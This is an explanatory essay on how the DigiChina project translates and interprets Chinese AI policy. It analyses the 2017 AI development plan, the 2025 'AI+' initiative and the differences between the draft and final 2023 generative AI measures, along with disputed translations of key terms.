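# How DigiChina translates and interprets Chinese AI policy documents

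## What is DigiChina, and how does it translate a policy document?

DigiChina is a network of specialists that translates Chinese technology policy into English and explains it to readers who don't know the language or the bureaucracy. It began in 2017 and is now based at Stanford University. Its subjects include cybersecurity law, data rules, artificial intelligence and the Chinese government's long effort to rely less on foreign technology. Its stated aim is to understand Chinese policy "through direct engagement with primary sources", which in practice has meant publishing translations alongside expert commentary.

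The founders worked at different universities, think tanks and consultancies, and at first collaborated informally. They included Rogier Creemers, a scholar of modern China at Leiden University in the Netherlands; Graham Webster, then at Yale Law School's China Center and now DigiChina's editor-in-chief; and the analysts Paul Triolo and Elsa Kania. In 2017 these four translated the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (AIDP), which China's cabinet, the State Council, had issued that July with goals through 2030. Their translation became a standard English version.

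DigiChina was first based at New America, a Washington think tank. In June 2019, New America announced that it would share the project with Stanford's new Cyber Policy Center, because DigiChina needed a university partner to reach its potential (New America, 2019). Stanford has published all new work since March 2021, and the older material moved there that October (New America, 2021). Early funding came from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab, and the Ford Foundation later became the main funder. People employed by other institutions have done much of the work, so the choice of what to translate has presumably depended partly on who had time.

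Webster made the case for the project in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, an interview from before the 2020 US election. He granted that China's political system is often opaque, but said that "if you happen to read Chinese, there's a lot that's publicly available" about what the government thinks and plans. He was disputing a claim that he said people in Washington often make, that nobody can know what China is doing on tech policy because it is all secret. Official English versions are a poor substitute for the Chinese texts. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of a press report on a leadership meeting about AI, the editor remarked that state media had, as often happens, given far less detail in English.

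### Which documents have legal force

Chinese AI policy reaches the public in several forms, and only some of them can bind a company.

| Document | Who issues it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, or its Standing Committee | Binding; only the constitution ranks higher |
| Administrative regulations | The State Council | Binding; rank below laws |
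| Measures | Usually ministries or regulators, such as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees online content and data | Binding once in force, "interim" measures included |
| Plan | The State Council, a ministry or a Party body; the NPC for the national five-year plan | Sets goals and tasks for officials; places few or no duties on companies |
| Draft for comment | The body preparing the rule | None |
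| Scholars' draft | Academics proposing a law | None; legislators may use it as a reference |
| Readout | State media, usually the Xinhua news agency | None; it summarizes a closed meeting |

According to China's State Council (2014), the National People's Congress passes basic laws on crime, civil matters and the organs of state, and its Standing Committee passes other laws. China Justice Observer's *What's Chinese Legal System?* (2020) ranks the binding instruments in four levels, with the constitution at the top and ministry rules at the bottom, beside local legislation. Most AI measures are at the bottom level.

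A document's title is an unreliable guide to its legal status. According to the Law Library of Congress' *A Guide to Chinese Legal Research* (2014), the first thing to check besides the title is which body issued the text. Both the State Council and ministries can issue "measures", but ministries may not call their rules "regulations". Looking for a promulgation order is a more dependable test, according to the guide. The premier signs the order for an administrative regulation, and the head of a department signs the one for a departmental rule. A text with neither is normally a "regulatory document", often titled "notice" or "opinion", and should not have the force of law. The State Council issued the AIDP under a notice, while the CAC and six other agencies issued China's 2023 rules on generative AI services under a numbered order.

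*Translation*, by Creemers, Dorwart and colleagues, is an English version of a five-year plan for "informatization" (the spread of digital technology through the economy and government) that a central commission issued in December 2021. Its drafters call it "a guideline for action" for localities and departments, so its audience is officials. For the national five-year plan, the Communist Party's Central Committee first approves a list of priorities, and the NPC then turns it into a more detailed outline, as a note to CSET's *Proposal of the Central Committee* explains. (CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also translates Chinese documents.) According to Pekingnology's 2021 newsletter *Select translations of the 14th FYP (2021-2025) and Objectives through 2035*, only the version the NPC adopts is final and legally binding. The legislature's vote gives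 a plan a standing that the AIDP lacks, but it doesn't make a growth target binding on companies.

Drafts for comment raise a different difficulty because nobody outside the ministry knows how long they will stay drafts. The public generally gets 30 days to respond. Tai and Webster (2019), in *DigiChina Digest*, listed five drafts implementing the Cybersecurity Law that Chinese agencies had published within about four weeks, two years after the law took effect. One covered transfers of personal information out of China, and Tai and Webster could not tell whether it replaced the 2017 drafts on the same subject or added to them.

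### From Chinese draft to English text

DigiChina's translation of the CAC's draft measures on generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, audio or video, is an example of how it works. The CAC released the Chinese text on April 11, 2023, and the DigiChina newsletter carried a translation the next day. *Translation* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) lists its four translators in randomized order, so that nobody ranks as lead translator, and names Webster as editor. The translators also disclose that they consulted a version by China Law Translate, another English-language source of Chinese legal texts, during editing. Links to the official source and an archived copy follow the English text, and the complete Chinese text comes after the links.

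The translators put their additions in square brackets. Where the Chinese has "programmable interfaces", the English adds "[i.e., APIs]", the term software developers use for the channels through which one program calls on another. Some additions matter more. The Chinese text applies the rules to services for the public within the territory of the People's Republic, and the translators write "[mainland] territory", which excludes Hong Kong and Macau. This is the translators' interpretation, and it is probably correct.

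Other translation choices aren't marked with brackets, so readers can check them only against the Chinese text below. In English, Article 2 applies to the research, development and use of generative AI products "and to the provision of services to the public", which sounds like two separate sets of activities. The Chinese has a comma there, and a single closing particle governs the whole condition, so the sentence can also mean only development and use that ends in a public service. The rules would cover a company building a model for its own staff on the first reading but not on the second. The translation also has a smaller slip, perhaps because several people worked on it quickly. It renders the same Chinese words as "state cyberspace and information department" in Article 6, with the CAC's name in brackets, and as "state cybersecurity and informatization department" in Article 7, so a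 reader with only the English could take them for two agencies.

DigiChina supplements its translations with two kinds of commentary. In a Forum, several invited specialists each comment briefly on one document or event; DigiChina opened one on the informatization plan together with its 21,000-word translation. A *Lexicon* entry discusses a single phrase. The entry on 网络强国, a slogan about national strength in network technology, defends DigiChina's usual translation, "cyber superpower", as conveying the scale of the ambition and the comparison with the United States. It also acknowledges that Chinese has a separate word for a superpower in the Cold War sense, and that officials have applied 强国 to steel, trade and soccer. "Cyber great power" would sometimes fit better, but China is arguably one already, and the slogan describes a goal.

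### Three terms that change the policy

In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI, and Xinhua published a readout. Several groups translated it, so readers can compare how they rendered the same Chinese sentences. DigiChina's contributors mostly worked from CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Another translation, *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025), comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the session, Webster used footnotes to flag where contributors departed from CSET's wording.

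| Chinese | DigiChina and its contributors | CSET | CSIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 安全 | "secure" (2018); "safe" or "secure" (2025) | "safety" | "safety" |
| 自主可控 | "independent/indigenous and controllable" | "autonomously controllable" | "autonomous, controllable" |
| 新型举国体制 | "new whole-of-nation" approach | "new structure for leveraging national capabilities" | "new national system" |

The word 安全 (*ānquán*) covers both safety and security. In English-language debate about AI, "safety" usually concerns harm that a system might do, including harm its makers didn't intend, while "security" suggests attackers, hostile states or, in China, threats to Party rule. A reader who finds "safe" in a leader's speech may take it as a sign that Beijing shares the worries of AI safety researchers, but will probably read "secure" as a reference to national security. In DigiChina's translation of the 2018 readout,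 Xi Jinping, China's top leader, asks for AI that is "secure, reliable, and controllable", directly after a mention of national security. In the 2025 readout the same Chinese phrase follows a call for risk monitoring and emergency response, and CSET chose "safety". Each choice suits its context, but a reader who compares the two English texts will see a shift from security to safety that isn't in the Chinese phrase. In a footnote, Webster calls a good translation of the word "rarely perfect", and DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025) entry on AI agents uses "safe/secure".

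The difficult part of translating 自主可控 (*zìzhǔ kěkòng*) is the first half. *Zìzhǔ* means "autonomous" in the Chinese term for "autonomous agent", as the entry on AI agents records, which supports CSET's translation, "autonomously controllable". But in a sentence about chips and software for AI, that phrase can sound like it describes a system that controls itself. Webster's note gives the meaning as freedom from troublesome foreign dependence or interference.

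That still leaves two English words, "indigenous" and "independent", and DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022) entry on the related slogan 自主创新 explains how they differ. "Indigenous innovation" fits the policy of Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, who wanted Chinese firms to move up the global value chain, as many governments want for their own. "Independent innovation" fits Xi's speeches from 2018 on, after US sanctions on Chinese technology companies, and implies that China is preparing to do without foreign suppliers. A chip designed by Chinese engineers but made on imported machines could pass as indigenous but hardly as independent. DigiChina does not choose between the two words in that entry and doubts that anyone can settle the question, but its April 2023 translation uses "indigenous".

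The third term, 新型举国体制, is literally a "new-type whole-nation system". Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025) renders it in English as "new system for mobilizing the resources nationwide". "Whole-of-nation" and "mobilizing" suggest a state that commands everyone toward one goal. CSET's "leveraging" could describe a research grant program, and "new national system" means almost nothing to an English reader. The researcher Kristy Loke, who used "whole-of-nation" in the Forum, took the phrase to mean strong government organization and funding combined with an admission that the market delivers the breakthroughs. Her explanation is more informative than any of the four renderings, though it is one specialist's reading of a slogan.

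### Johnston's warning

In *Translation Matters*, Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston traces how one translation of a line from a 2013 speech by Xi spread. A November 2020 report on China by the US State Department's Policy Planning Staff quoted the speech, translating Xi as looking to "a future where we will win the initiative and have the dominant position". The department tied the line to a conclusion that China seeks global hegemony. Hal Brands of Johns Hopkins University cited the same words when he wrote that debate over China's intentions was growing stale.

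The Chinese slogan is 赢得主动、赢得优势、赢得未来, literally "win the initiative, win the advantage, win the future". Johnston points out that enumeration commas, which separate items in a list, come between the phrases, so the grammar doesn't make dominance the end point. About a quarter of the newspaper articles he surveyed put the items in a different order. 优势 can mean a dominant position, but official English versions of the slogan tend to use "advantage".

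Johnston then looked at where else the slogan appears. Writers had applied it to high technology in Hunan province, students' own futures and the failings of lazy young officials. Of 381 articles in a Chinese database explaining Xi's thinking on diplomacy, one contained the slogan. The State Department had also relied on Xi's mention, in the same passage, of a socialism "superior to capitalism". Johnston traces that phrase to Deng Xiaoping, who said in 1987 that such a socialism first required ending poverty in China.

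These counts are strong evidence against treating the slogan as code for world domination, but weaker evidence of what Xi meant on one occasion, since a common phrase can still have a particular meaning. Johnston claims only that the sentence cannot settle the debate. He acknowledges that internal Party documents might support the State Department's reading, but says he knows of none that have surfaced.

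He proposes double-blind peer review for translations that matter to policy, or a wiki where language experts could correct a posted text. He also wants authors to print alternative renderings and explain their choice. DigiChina comes closest to this last proposal, with its brackets, footnotes and Lexicon entries. It also prints the Chinese, which lets outsiders do some of the reviewing. Its editing falls well short of blind review because the translators and editor know one another, and in April 2023 they had about a day. No translator can stop a reader from quoting one sentence of a long document out of context, or establish whether an official means a slogan or recites it as political cover.

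The words Johnston wrote about reappeared in the 2025 readout, in which Xi spoke of what China must do to 赢得优势 in AI. CSIS, which published Johnston's essay, translates this as "gain an advantage". CSET translates it as "win superiority" and writes in its introductory summary that Xi stressed the importance of "achieving superiority in AI". None of Webster's footnotes in the Forum mentions the phrase.

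### Less translation, more commentary

DigiChina translated the Politburo readout itself in 2018, but in 2025 it relied on CSET's English translation. In *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan*, Webster told Hendrix (2025) that translation had become "a little less important" to the project in recent years, though it still published occasional in-depth reports on single subjects. He gave no reason for the change. The newsletter's archive supports his account. After the generative AI draft of April 2023, it lists Forums, essays and reports, but no further translations up to May 2025.

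The most likely explanation is that English versions are now easy to get. CSET and CSIS both publish translations regularly. For the national five-year plan of March 2026, EUCLERA, a technical-assistance project on Chinese legal reform, published *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. The newsletter Sinocism published *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a complete bilingual text translated by an AI tool, Claude Cowork. In 2021, Pekingnology told its readers that good translation software would give them a pretty good idea of the whole plan.

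DigiChina discussed that plan in its *Forum* (2026), where the earlier translation problem came up again. The plan encourages researchers to explore paths toward 通用人工智能. Triolo's comment translates this as "artificial general intelligence", the phrase American companies use for a machine that matches or exceeds human ability in every area. Johanna Costigan, who edited the Forum with Webster, translates it as "general-purpose AI" in her comment and explains that the Chinese term describes how widely a tool can be used. Webster had warned in the 2025 interview that people in China understand the term in different ways, and that outsiders should ask what a speaker has in mind before assuming it means superintelligence.

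## Was the 2017 AI plan a blueprint, a wish list or something else?

The AIDP was one of DigiChina's first major translations, and its four translators formed different views of it. The State Council issued the plan under a one-sentence notice to every provincial government, ministry and agency directly beneath it. The Chinese notice ends 请认真贯彻执行, which another English version, the Foundation for Law and International Affairs' *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), translates as "please carefully implement". DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the standard English version, includes the notice's title but not this sentence, so its readers don't see that the State Council was giving instructions to officials.

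The State Council set goals for three dates.

| Deadline | Standing in AI | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced countries; industry in the "first echelon" | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Initial system of laws and regulations |
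| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications world-leading | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws and regulations |

A trillion yuan was then about $148 billion. To go from one target to the next, the core industry would have to grow by about 22 percent a year until 2025 and 20 percent a year after that. Related industries would have to grow by 38 percent a year and then by only 15 percent. The list of goals doesn't explain the difference or define "core" and "related". In the introduction to DigiChina's October 2019 special report, *AI Policy and China*, the editors suggested that the drafters might admit the numbers were "educated guesses".

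Most of the plan is a list of tasks, including software to help courts analyze cases, health monitors for old people, food safety warnings, AI courses in schools, and the transfer of AI technology between civilian and military users. The section on resources doesn't specify a sum of money. Officials were to use existing funds and attract private investment. A high-level group on science and technology reform was to coordinate the work, and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) was to run an implementation office, with annual assessments of progress.

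### The goal for 2030

The plan's most famous phrase is the 2030 goal for China to become 世界主要人工智能创新中心, which DigiChina translates as "the world's primary AI innovation center". *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), a commentary by the translators, uses "primary" in its introduction and "premier" in Elsa Kania's section. Both words imply a single center, though "primary" suggests the most important one and "premier" the best.

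The Chinese is less definite, because it has no articles and 主要 (*zhǔyào*) can mean either "main" or "major". Elsewhere, the plan puts 世界主要 before "developed countries", and DigiChina translates the phrase as "the world's major developed countries". On that reading, the goal is to become *a* major center. But 主要 can also refer to a single thing, as in the 2025 goal for AI to become "the main driving force" of industrial upgrading.

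Official English versions used the more modest wording. *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (China's State Council, 2017) has "a global innovation center", and *China issues guideline for developing artificial intelligence* (Zhang, 2017), in the state-run *China Daily*, has "an innovation center". The two appeared within an hour of each other and may have had a common source. Neither translates 主要, so they are weak evidence of what the drafters meant.

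"A major" is therefore a legitimate translation, and DigiChina could have put it in brackets as an alternative. The plan would still be ambitious with that wording, because the same paragraph sets a goal of "world-leading levels" and the next refers to occupying the "commanding heights" of AI technology. The choice of article affects only whether China expected to share the lead with other countries.

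### Three readings by the translators

Rogier Creemers placed the plan in a tradition of central planning. In his account, Party leaders identify one fundamental tension in society and derive smaller problems from it. The tension at that time was between people's material needs and lagging productivity, and AI was one more tool for solving the resulting problems. He contrasted the plan with the American moon landing, which had a single clear objective. The plan looked to him like "a Santa's list of desiderata and objectives", with little on how to achieve them beyond spending money, and he thought some phrases were there only to placate parts of the bureaucracy.

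Creemers then warned against two mistakes. One was to dismiss such plans as "merely a paper-generating exercise", since officials spend real political capital on drafting them and would invest considerable resources in carrying this one out. The other was to see the plan only as a "ploy for world domination", since its drafters were mostly concerned with problems at home, such as the cost of health care in an aging country, and military modernization was one goal among many.

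Paul Triolo and Graham Webster asked whose interests the plan served. They saw the influence of MOST, a "waning" ministry that had tied AI to nearly every other major science program and would gain a new office under the plan. A MOST vice minister, Wang Zhigang, presented the plan to the press in Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017). But private companies had the data and could pay for the best researchers. Triolo and Webster expected China to be among the leaders in several applications by 2030, though perhaps not because of a government plan. They also doubted that one country could lead in AI generally, because a system trained on Chinese speech won't necessarily sell to speakers of other languages.

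Kania took the plan's ambitions more literally. She saw a detailed agenda with sustained attention and significant funding, not just rhetoric about innovation that might remain aspirational. She thought China might lead the world in AI and possibly surpass the United States. She acknowledged the weaknesses that the plan's drafters had listed, including chips and a shortage of talent, and she gave much more space than Creemers did to surveillance and military uses.

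The plan's list of tasks describes in detail what the government wanted but gives little detail on how to get it, so Creemers and Kania were each partly right. On funding, Creemers's description is closer to the text. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), a retrospective from a Washington think tank, concludes that the plan created no new financial mechanism. The plan redirected a system of government venture capital funds that had existed since 2005. This could still direct a lot of money, because officials had been setting up an average of 238 such funds a year.

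Kania disagreed with Triolo and Webster about whose actions would matter most. This could not be settled from the plan's text alone, because it depended on what ministries, cities and companies did next.

### Implementation, 2017 to 2020

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology responded quickly, issuing a three-year action plan in December 2017 to implement the AIDP, with numerical targets for 2020. Under the plan, as Triolo and Kania translated it for DigiChina, facial recognition systems should detect more than 97 percent of faces in complex moving scenes and correctly identify more than 90 percent. Chinese speech recognition should average 96 percent accuracy, and translation between Chinese and English should exceed 85 percent. Chips for training neural networks should reach 128 trillion operations per second.

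These targets are far more concrete than "world-leading", but some are hard to check. The ministry's target for translation accuracy, for example, includes no standard set of texts or method of scoring errors, so a company could choose an easy test and report success.

The Education Ministry followed in April 2018 with a plan whose title CSET translates as *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*. The plan describes itself as "written specifically to implement" the AIDP and includes plans for 50 AI faculties or research centers. Two ministries had thus turned the AIDP into work programs within nine months, which is good evidence that it had practical effect.

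Triolo and Goodrich's DigiChina essay *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) describes the rest of the response to the plan. MOST led the new implementation office, which included 15 other agencies. Three military organizations had seats, which supports Kania's emphasis on military use but doesn't show that it was the plan's main purpose. Five of the 27 members of an advisory committee came from companies. Shanghai, Tianjin, Wuhan and other cities issued their own plans, and a development zone in Wuhan promised 200 million yuan a year for talent and innovation. Beijing announced an AI industrial park in an outlying district, apparently without major resources.

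Triolo and Goodrich doubted that this activity would change much. Earlier national pushes on the internet of things and big data seemed to have faded. The government had named Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and the speech recognition company iFlytek to a "national team", each with a field to lead, but all four were already working in those fields. They suggested that officials were "keen to take credit". They expected government purchasing, especially by cities, to help more than grants to companies that already had plenty of capital.

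The same essay shows how easily Creemers's warning about domination was overlooked. One of its tables calls the AIDP a "roadmap for China to dominate AI sector globally by 2030", although the essay's argument is much more cautious.

MOST's loss of influence supports Triolo and Webster's view of the plan as a bureaucratic bid, and suggests that the bid failed. According to the Carnegie Endowment, MOST led AI policy under the AIDP until early 2020, less than three years into the thirteen-year plan, but was then "clearly secondary" to the CAC. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, gained influence as a coordinator.

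### Lucero's argument about paralysis

Triolo and Webster had praised the drafters for an "uncommonly foresighted approach" to laws and ethics. Karman Lucero argued almost the opposite in *In China, Planning Towards AI Policy Paralysis* (2020), an article for DigiChina's 2019 special report. Governing a new technology requires room to experiment and make mistakes, but the Party was tightening control over agencies, courts and companies. By declaring AI a national priority, the plan made mistakes more politically risky, so officials had more reason to do nothing. At least 15 agencies with a history of infighting had helped draft the plan. Lucero pointed out that China still had no national law on autonomous vehicle safety and that medical apps were largely unregulated.

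He admitted that nobody knew for certain why the laws were missing. In a longer law journal article, *Artificial Intelligence Regulation and China's Future*, Lucero (2019) made the general point that plans "do not always reflect reality". Slow regulation is also common in countries without Chinese-style planning, so it is hard to blame the AIDP.

Later events went against the prediction of paralysis, at least for online services. The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and those on synthetic media in January 2023, and rules on generative AI followed that July. Political control seems to have produced regulation in this area, because the Party worried about what algorithms would show people. Other parts of Lucero's argument held up better. The Carnegie Endowment judges many provisions in the first two sets of rules, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive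 energy", too vague to enforce, and China put off a comprehensive AI law.

### What the output targets can prove

Whether China met the AIDP's output targets for 2020 and 2025 depends on what one counts as the AI industry. A manufacturer of security cameras with facial recognition could belong to the core industry, a related industry or neither, and moving a few large companies between categories could decide the result. Local governments that want credit for AI also have a reason to define the industry broadly.

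Even an undisputed success would not show that the plan caused it, because the industry was already growing fast. China's share of worldwide equity funding for AI startups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The State Council published the plan in late July 2017, but Triolo and Goodrich date the increase in deals to early that year. Investors might have anticipated the plan, or the drafters might have set targets they expected the industry to reach anyway. Measuring the plan's effect would require knowing how the industry would have grown without it.

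The goal of joining the "first echelon" by 2020 illustrates the difficulty. Gregory Allen attended conferences and met officials on four trips to China in late 2018. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, he reported that China's leaders considered the goal achieved by mid-2018. He agreed, with reservations about chips and top talent. A report from Tsinghua University ranked China first in AI papers, patents and venture capital. But the plan was only about a year old in mid-2018. New university programs can't produce graduates in a year, let alone a leading research base, so most of the credit must belong to earlier investment and to companies.

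### Strategy and incentives

Allen used the AIDP mainly as evidence of what China's leaders wanted. He put the plan and Made in China 2025, an industrial policy, at the core of the country's AI strategy. Xi repeated the AIDP's main conclusions at the Politburo's study session on AI in October 2018, calling for China to be in the front ranks of AI theory and to have critical technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". National and local spending was secret, but Allen thought it was clearly in the tens of billions of dollars. At least two regional governments had each committed 100 billion yuan.

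This is a good argument that the goals were sincere, but it is weaker evidence that the AIDP itself was directing the money. Allen also cited a Tsinghua analysis of policy documents, which found that Made in China 2025 had done more than any other policy to shape regional governments' AI policies. The AIDP may have had less influence in the provinces than its fame abroad suggests.

A year earlier, MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), by Matt Sheehan, had explained how a plan affects behavior. MacroPolo was a think tank that studied China's economy. Sheehan contrasted the AIDP with the high-speed rail network, which central officials designed and state companies built, because expertise in AI was in private companies. He counted 530 English words of strategic objectives in the plan and 6,704 of tasks, and thought foreign readers had concentrated on the wrong part.

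The plan's tasks include things a mayor can buy or subsidize, which are easier to act on than an order to lead the world by 2030, and success may help with promotion. Sheehan imagined the central government handing local officials a list of gifts it would like and saying "surprise me". A police bureau in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on software to track people on camera, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund. Sheehan expected tens of billions of dollars in waste and corruption, and thought that leaders in Beijing had accepted this.

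Sheehan agreed with Creemers that the plan was a wish list but thought Creemers had underrated how well a wish list can work. A long, unranked list lets a port city and a farming province each find something suitable, even if it looks incoherent as a national strategy. Sheehan made exceptions for AI chips and military projects, where the central government gave more direct orders. The weakest part of his account is the link to officials' promotion, since the criteria for evaluating them are not public. He inferred the link from how the system generally works and from the projects that followed.

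Sheehan also predicted that this method would be better at spreading proven technology than at producing breakthroughs. The record so far fits his prediction. ChatGPT's release showed that Chinese developers had fallen behind despite years of heavy investment. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model at the global frontier. The Carnegie Endowment describes China's leaders as "seemingly surprised" by it, which suggests that they had not planned the breakthrough.

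Allen and Sheehan disagree less than their titles suggest. Allen was explaining what the leadership wanted, and he too wrote that regional governments were mainly responsible for carrying it out. For companies and local officials, "wish list" is the best short description of the AIDP. For MOST and the other ministries, it was closer to an assignment, because they had to open offices and write reports. "Blueprint" fits only a few areas, such as chips.

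### The "AI+" plan of 2025

In August 2025 the State Council issued another major AI document, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, on putting AI to use across the economy, government and society. This time the NDRC wrote it. The plan covers six areas, from scientific research to public services, and aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach a "penetration rate" of over 70 percent by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030.

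In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan applied his 2018 account to a new plan. He now described such plans as "call-and-response": leaders announce a priority, and officials, investors and universities respond with projects. The targets matter mainly as a signal. When he asked several people, some of them Chinese specialists in law or policy, whether the 90 percent target applied to the six areas or to the whole economy, he got different answers. *China's next five-year bet*, from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, raised the same problem about the next five-year plan: "if the plan works, how will we know?"

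Sheehan believed that the 2017 plan had made a real difference. He based this on conversations at the time with entrepreneurs, investors and students, and on the surge of startups and research that followed, rather than on output figures. He admitted that nobody can fully separate a policy's effect from existing momentum, so his view is informed but weaker evidence than a measurement would be.

He was more doubtful about the new plan because local governments had less to spend. Fiscal revenue had fallen from about 25 percent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 percent in 2025. Private investment in Chinese AI companies had dropped from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, and many investors no longer trusted the government after its crackdown on technology companies. Adding AI to a factory is also harder than adding mobile payments to a restaurant. But rich cities such as Shenzhen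 could still pay for trials, and the plan gave officials political cover to experiment. It might also encourage courts to let AI companies train on copyrighted work.

Sheehan leaned toward expecting the plan to have little effect. He thought China might well spread AI through its economy within a decade, but said the plan would not be the reason. That position is hard to disprove because he attributed any success to other causes in advance. Still, his explanation accounts for how similar documents from the same body can have very different effects depending on how much money local officials have, which a close reading of the two plans could not do.

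Others read the 2025 plan as part of a single long-term design. Johnson (2025), in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*, traced a line from the AIDP's research goals to the "AI+" plan and concluded that artificial general intelligence had become an explicit policy goal. Sheehan pointed out that the "AI+" plan doesn't cite AGI as the source of the changes it promises and says little about frontier models. He granted that a separate, secret program was possible, but because chips, money and talent were all scarce, he took the plan's emphasis on applications as a sign of what the Party most wanted. He thought such plans have most of their effect within about two years, which for "AI+" means by August 2027, the same year as its 70 percent target.

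## What did the 2023 generative AI rules show about reading drafts?

Readers can test an interpretation of a draft rule more exactly than an interpretation of a plan, because they can check each clause against the final text. The CAC accepted comments on its April 2023 draft measures on generative AI until May 10. The final version, the Generative AI Measures, is dated July 10, came out on July 13 and took effect on August 15.

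The CAC's generative AI draft added to two earlier sets of rules. Its 2021 provisions on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what a user sees next, set up a registry where companies must file details of algorithms that could sway public opinion. According to The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*, the CAC issued those provisions in response to public anger over online shops that charged customers different prices and over the treatment of delivery workers. Its 2022 provisions on "deep synthesis", or software-generated media, required companies to label such content. Matt Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2023), called these two sets of rules and the generative AI draft China's most concrete and impactful regulations on algorithms and AI, and identified control of information as a central goal of all three.

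### The draft and the final text

DigiChina translated the draft and held a Forum on it, but does not appear to have published a comparison with the final version. In August 2023, introducing a later Forum, Webster wrote only that the government had acted quickly in drafting, "significantly revising" and implementing the rules.

Others published the detailed comparisons of the draft and final rules. China Law Translate published a comparison chart, and Pekingnology linked to a complete one in Chinese. Sun and Zeng compared the versions in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, a guest post for the Future of Privacy Forum, a US nonprofit. Laney Zhang's *China*, published by the Library of Congress, is a shorter summary. Two DigiChina contributors also wrote about the changes for other outlets. Qiheng Chen wrote the China Project article, and Yan Luo of the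 law firm Covington & Burling co-wrote Inside Privacy's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023).

The table takes the April text from DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). The July text is China Law Translate's English version, which appears in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

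| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Art. 2: "research, development, and use" of generative AI products, and services to the public | Art. 2: services to the public; exempts organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public |
| Accuracy of output | Art. 4: content "shall be true and accurate" | Art. 4: "effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability |
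| Training data | Art. 7: providers must be able to "ensure" its veracity, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Art. 7: "effective measures" to increase these qualities |
| Security assessment | Art. 6: before any service to the public | Art. 17: for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" |
| Real names | Art. 9: users must give their real identity | No such clause; Art. 9 requires a service agreement with registered users |
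| Profiling | Art. 11: no profiling from users' inputs and usage | No such ban; Art. 11 forbids collecting unnecessary personal information |
| Forbidden output | Art. 15: filter it, and retrain within three months to prevent a repeat | Art. 14: stop and remove it promptly, correct the problem by means such as retraining, and report it; no deadline |
| Fines | Art. 20: 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases that no higher law covers | Art. 21: no fine in such cases; regulators can still suspend the service |
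| Issued by | The CAC | The CAC and six other agencies |

Nearly all these changes helped companies, but some are smaller than they look. The Chinese wording of the draft's Article 2 was ambiguous about research, so the exemption may have clarified what the CAC originally meant. The draft based its real-name requirement on the Cybersecurity Law, which stayed in force, so deleting the clause did not give users a right to sign up anonymously. Providers can still face penalties under the cybersecurity, data security and privacy laws.

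The narrower security assessment is the hardest change to judge because the CAC never defined which generative AI services could mobilize society. A popular chatbot would be an obvious candidate. Eleven companies had reportedly completed algorithm filings by September 4, 2023, less than three weeks after the rules took effect, but Sun and Zeng could not tell whether all eleven had been required to file.

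Some of the published comparisons overstate how much the CAC loosened the draft. The Library of Congress reported that the CAC had removed the language making providers responsible for the legality of their data sources. It did, but Article 7 of the final rules still requires data from lawful sources and extends the duty to foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build products. Sun and Zeng wrote that providers now only had to stop and remove illegal content, which omits the requirement to retrain the model. The China Project called the words "to the public" an important addition, although the draft already contained them.

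The agencies also added requirements for providers to report illegal content to the authorities and give inspectors technical and data support. Under Article 20, the CAC can have other bodies block foreign services that break Chinese rules.

### Why the text changed

Sun and Zeng attribute several of the revisions to comments from companies, including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from research institutes linked to the industry ministry. This is plausible because the CAC softened the demands that developers would have found hardest to meet. But it is an inference from the results, since the agencies did not explain each edit. The CAC approved its version on May 23, only 13 days after comments closed, so it must have either revised quickly or already had changes in mind.

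The extra agencies may have mattered too. Chen thought the science ministry, MOST, would counterbalance the CAC's focus on security. He also thought the list of issuers showed the emphasis on innovation, because it put MOST and the NDRC above the industry and police ministries. That is weak evidence, because the education ministry is listed above MOST and the order is probably protocol. Three new articles promoting innovation are better evidence for his view. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School told AFP that many of the strictest controls now yielded significantly to the goal of promoting development (Teng, 2023).

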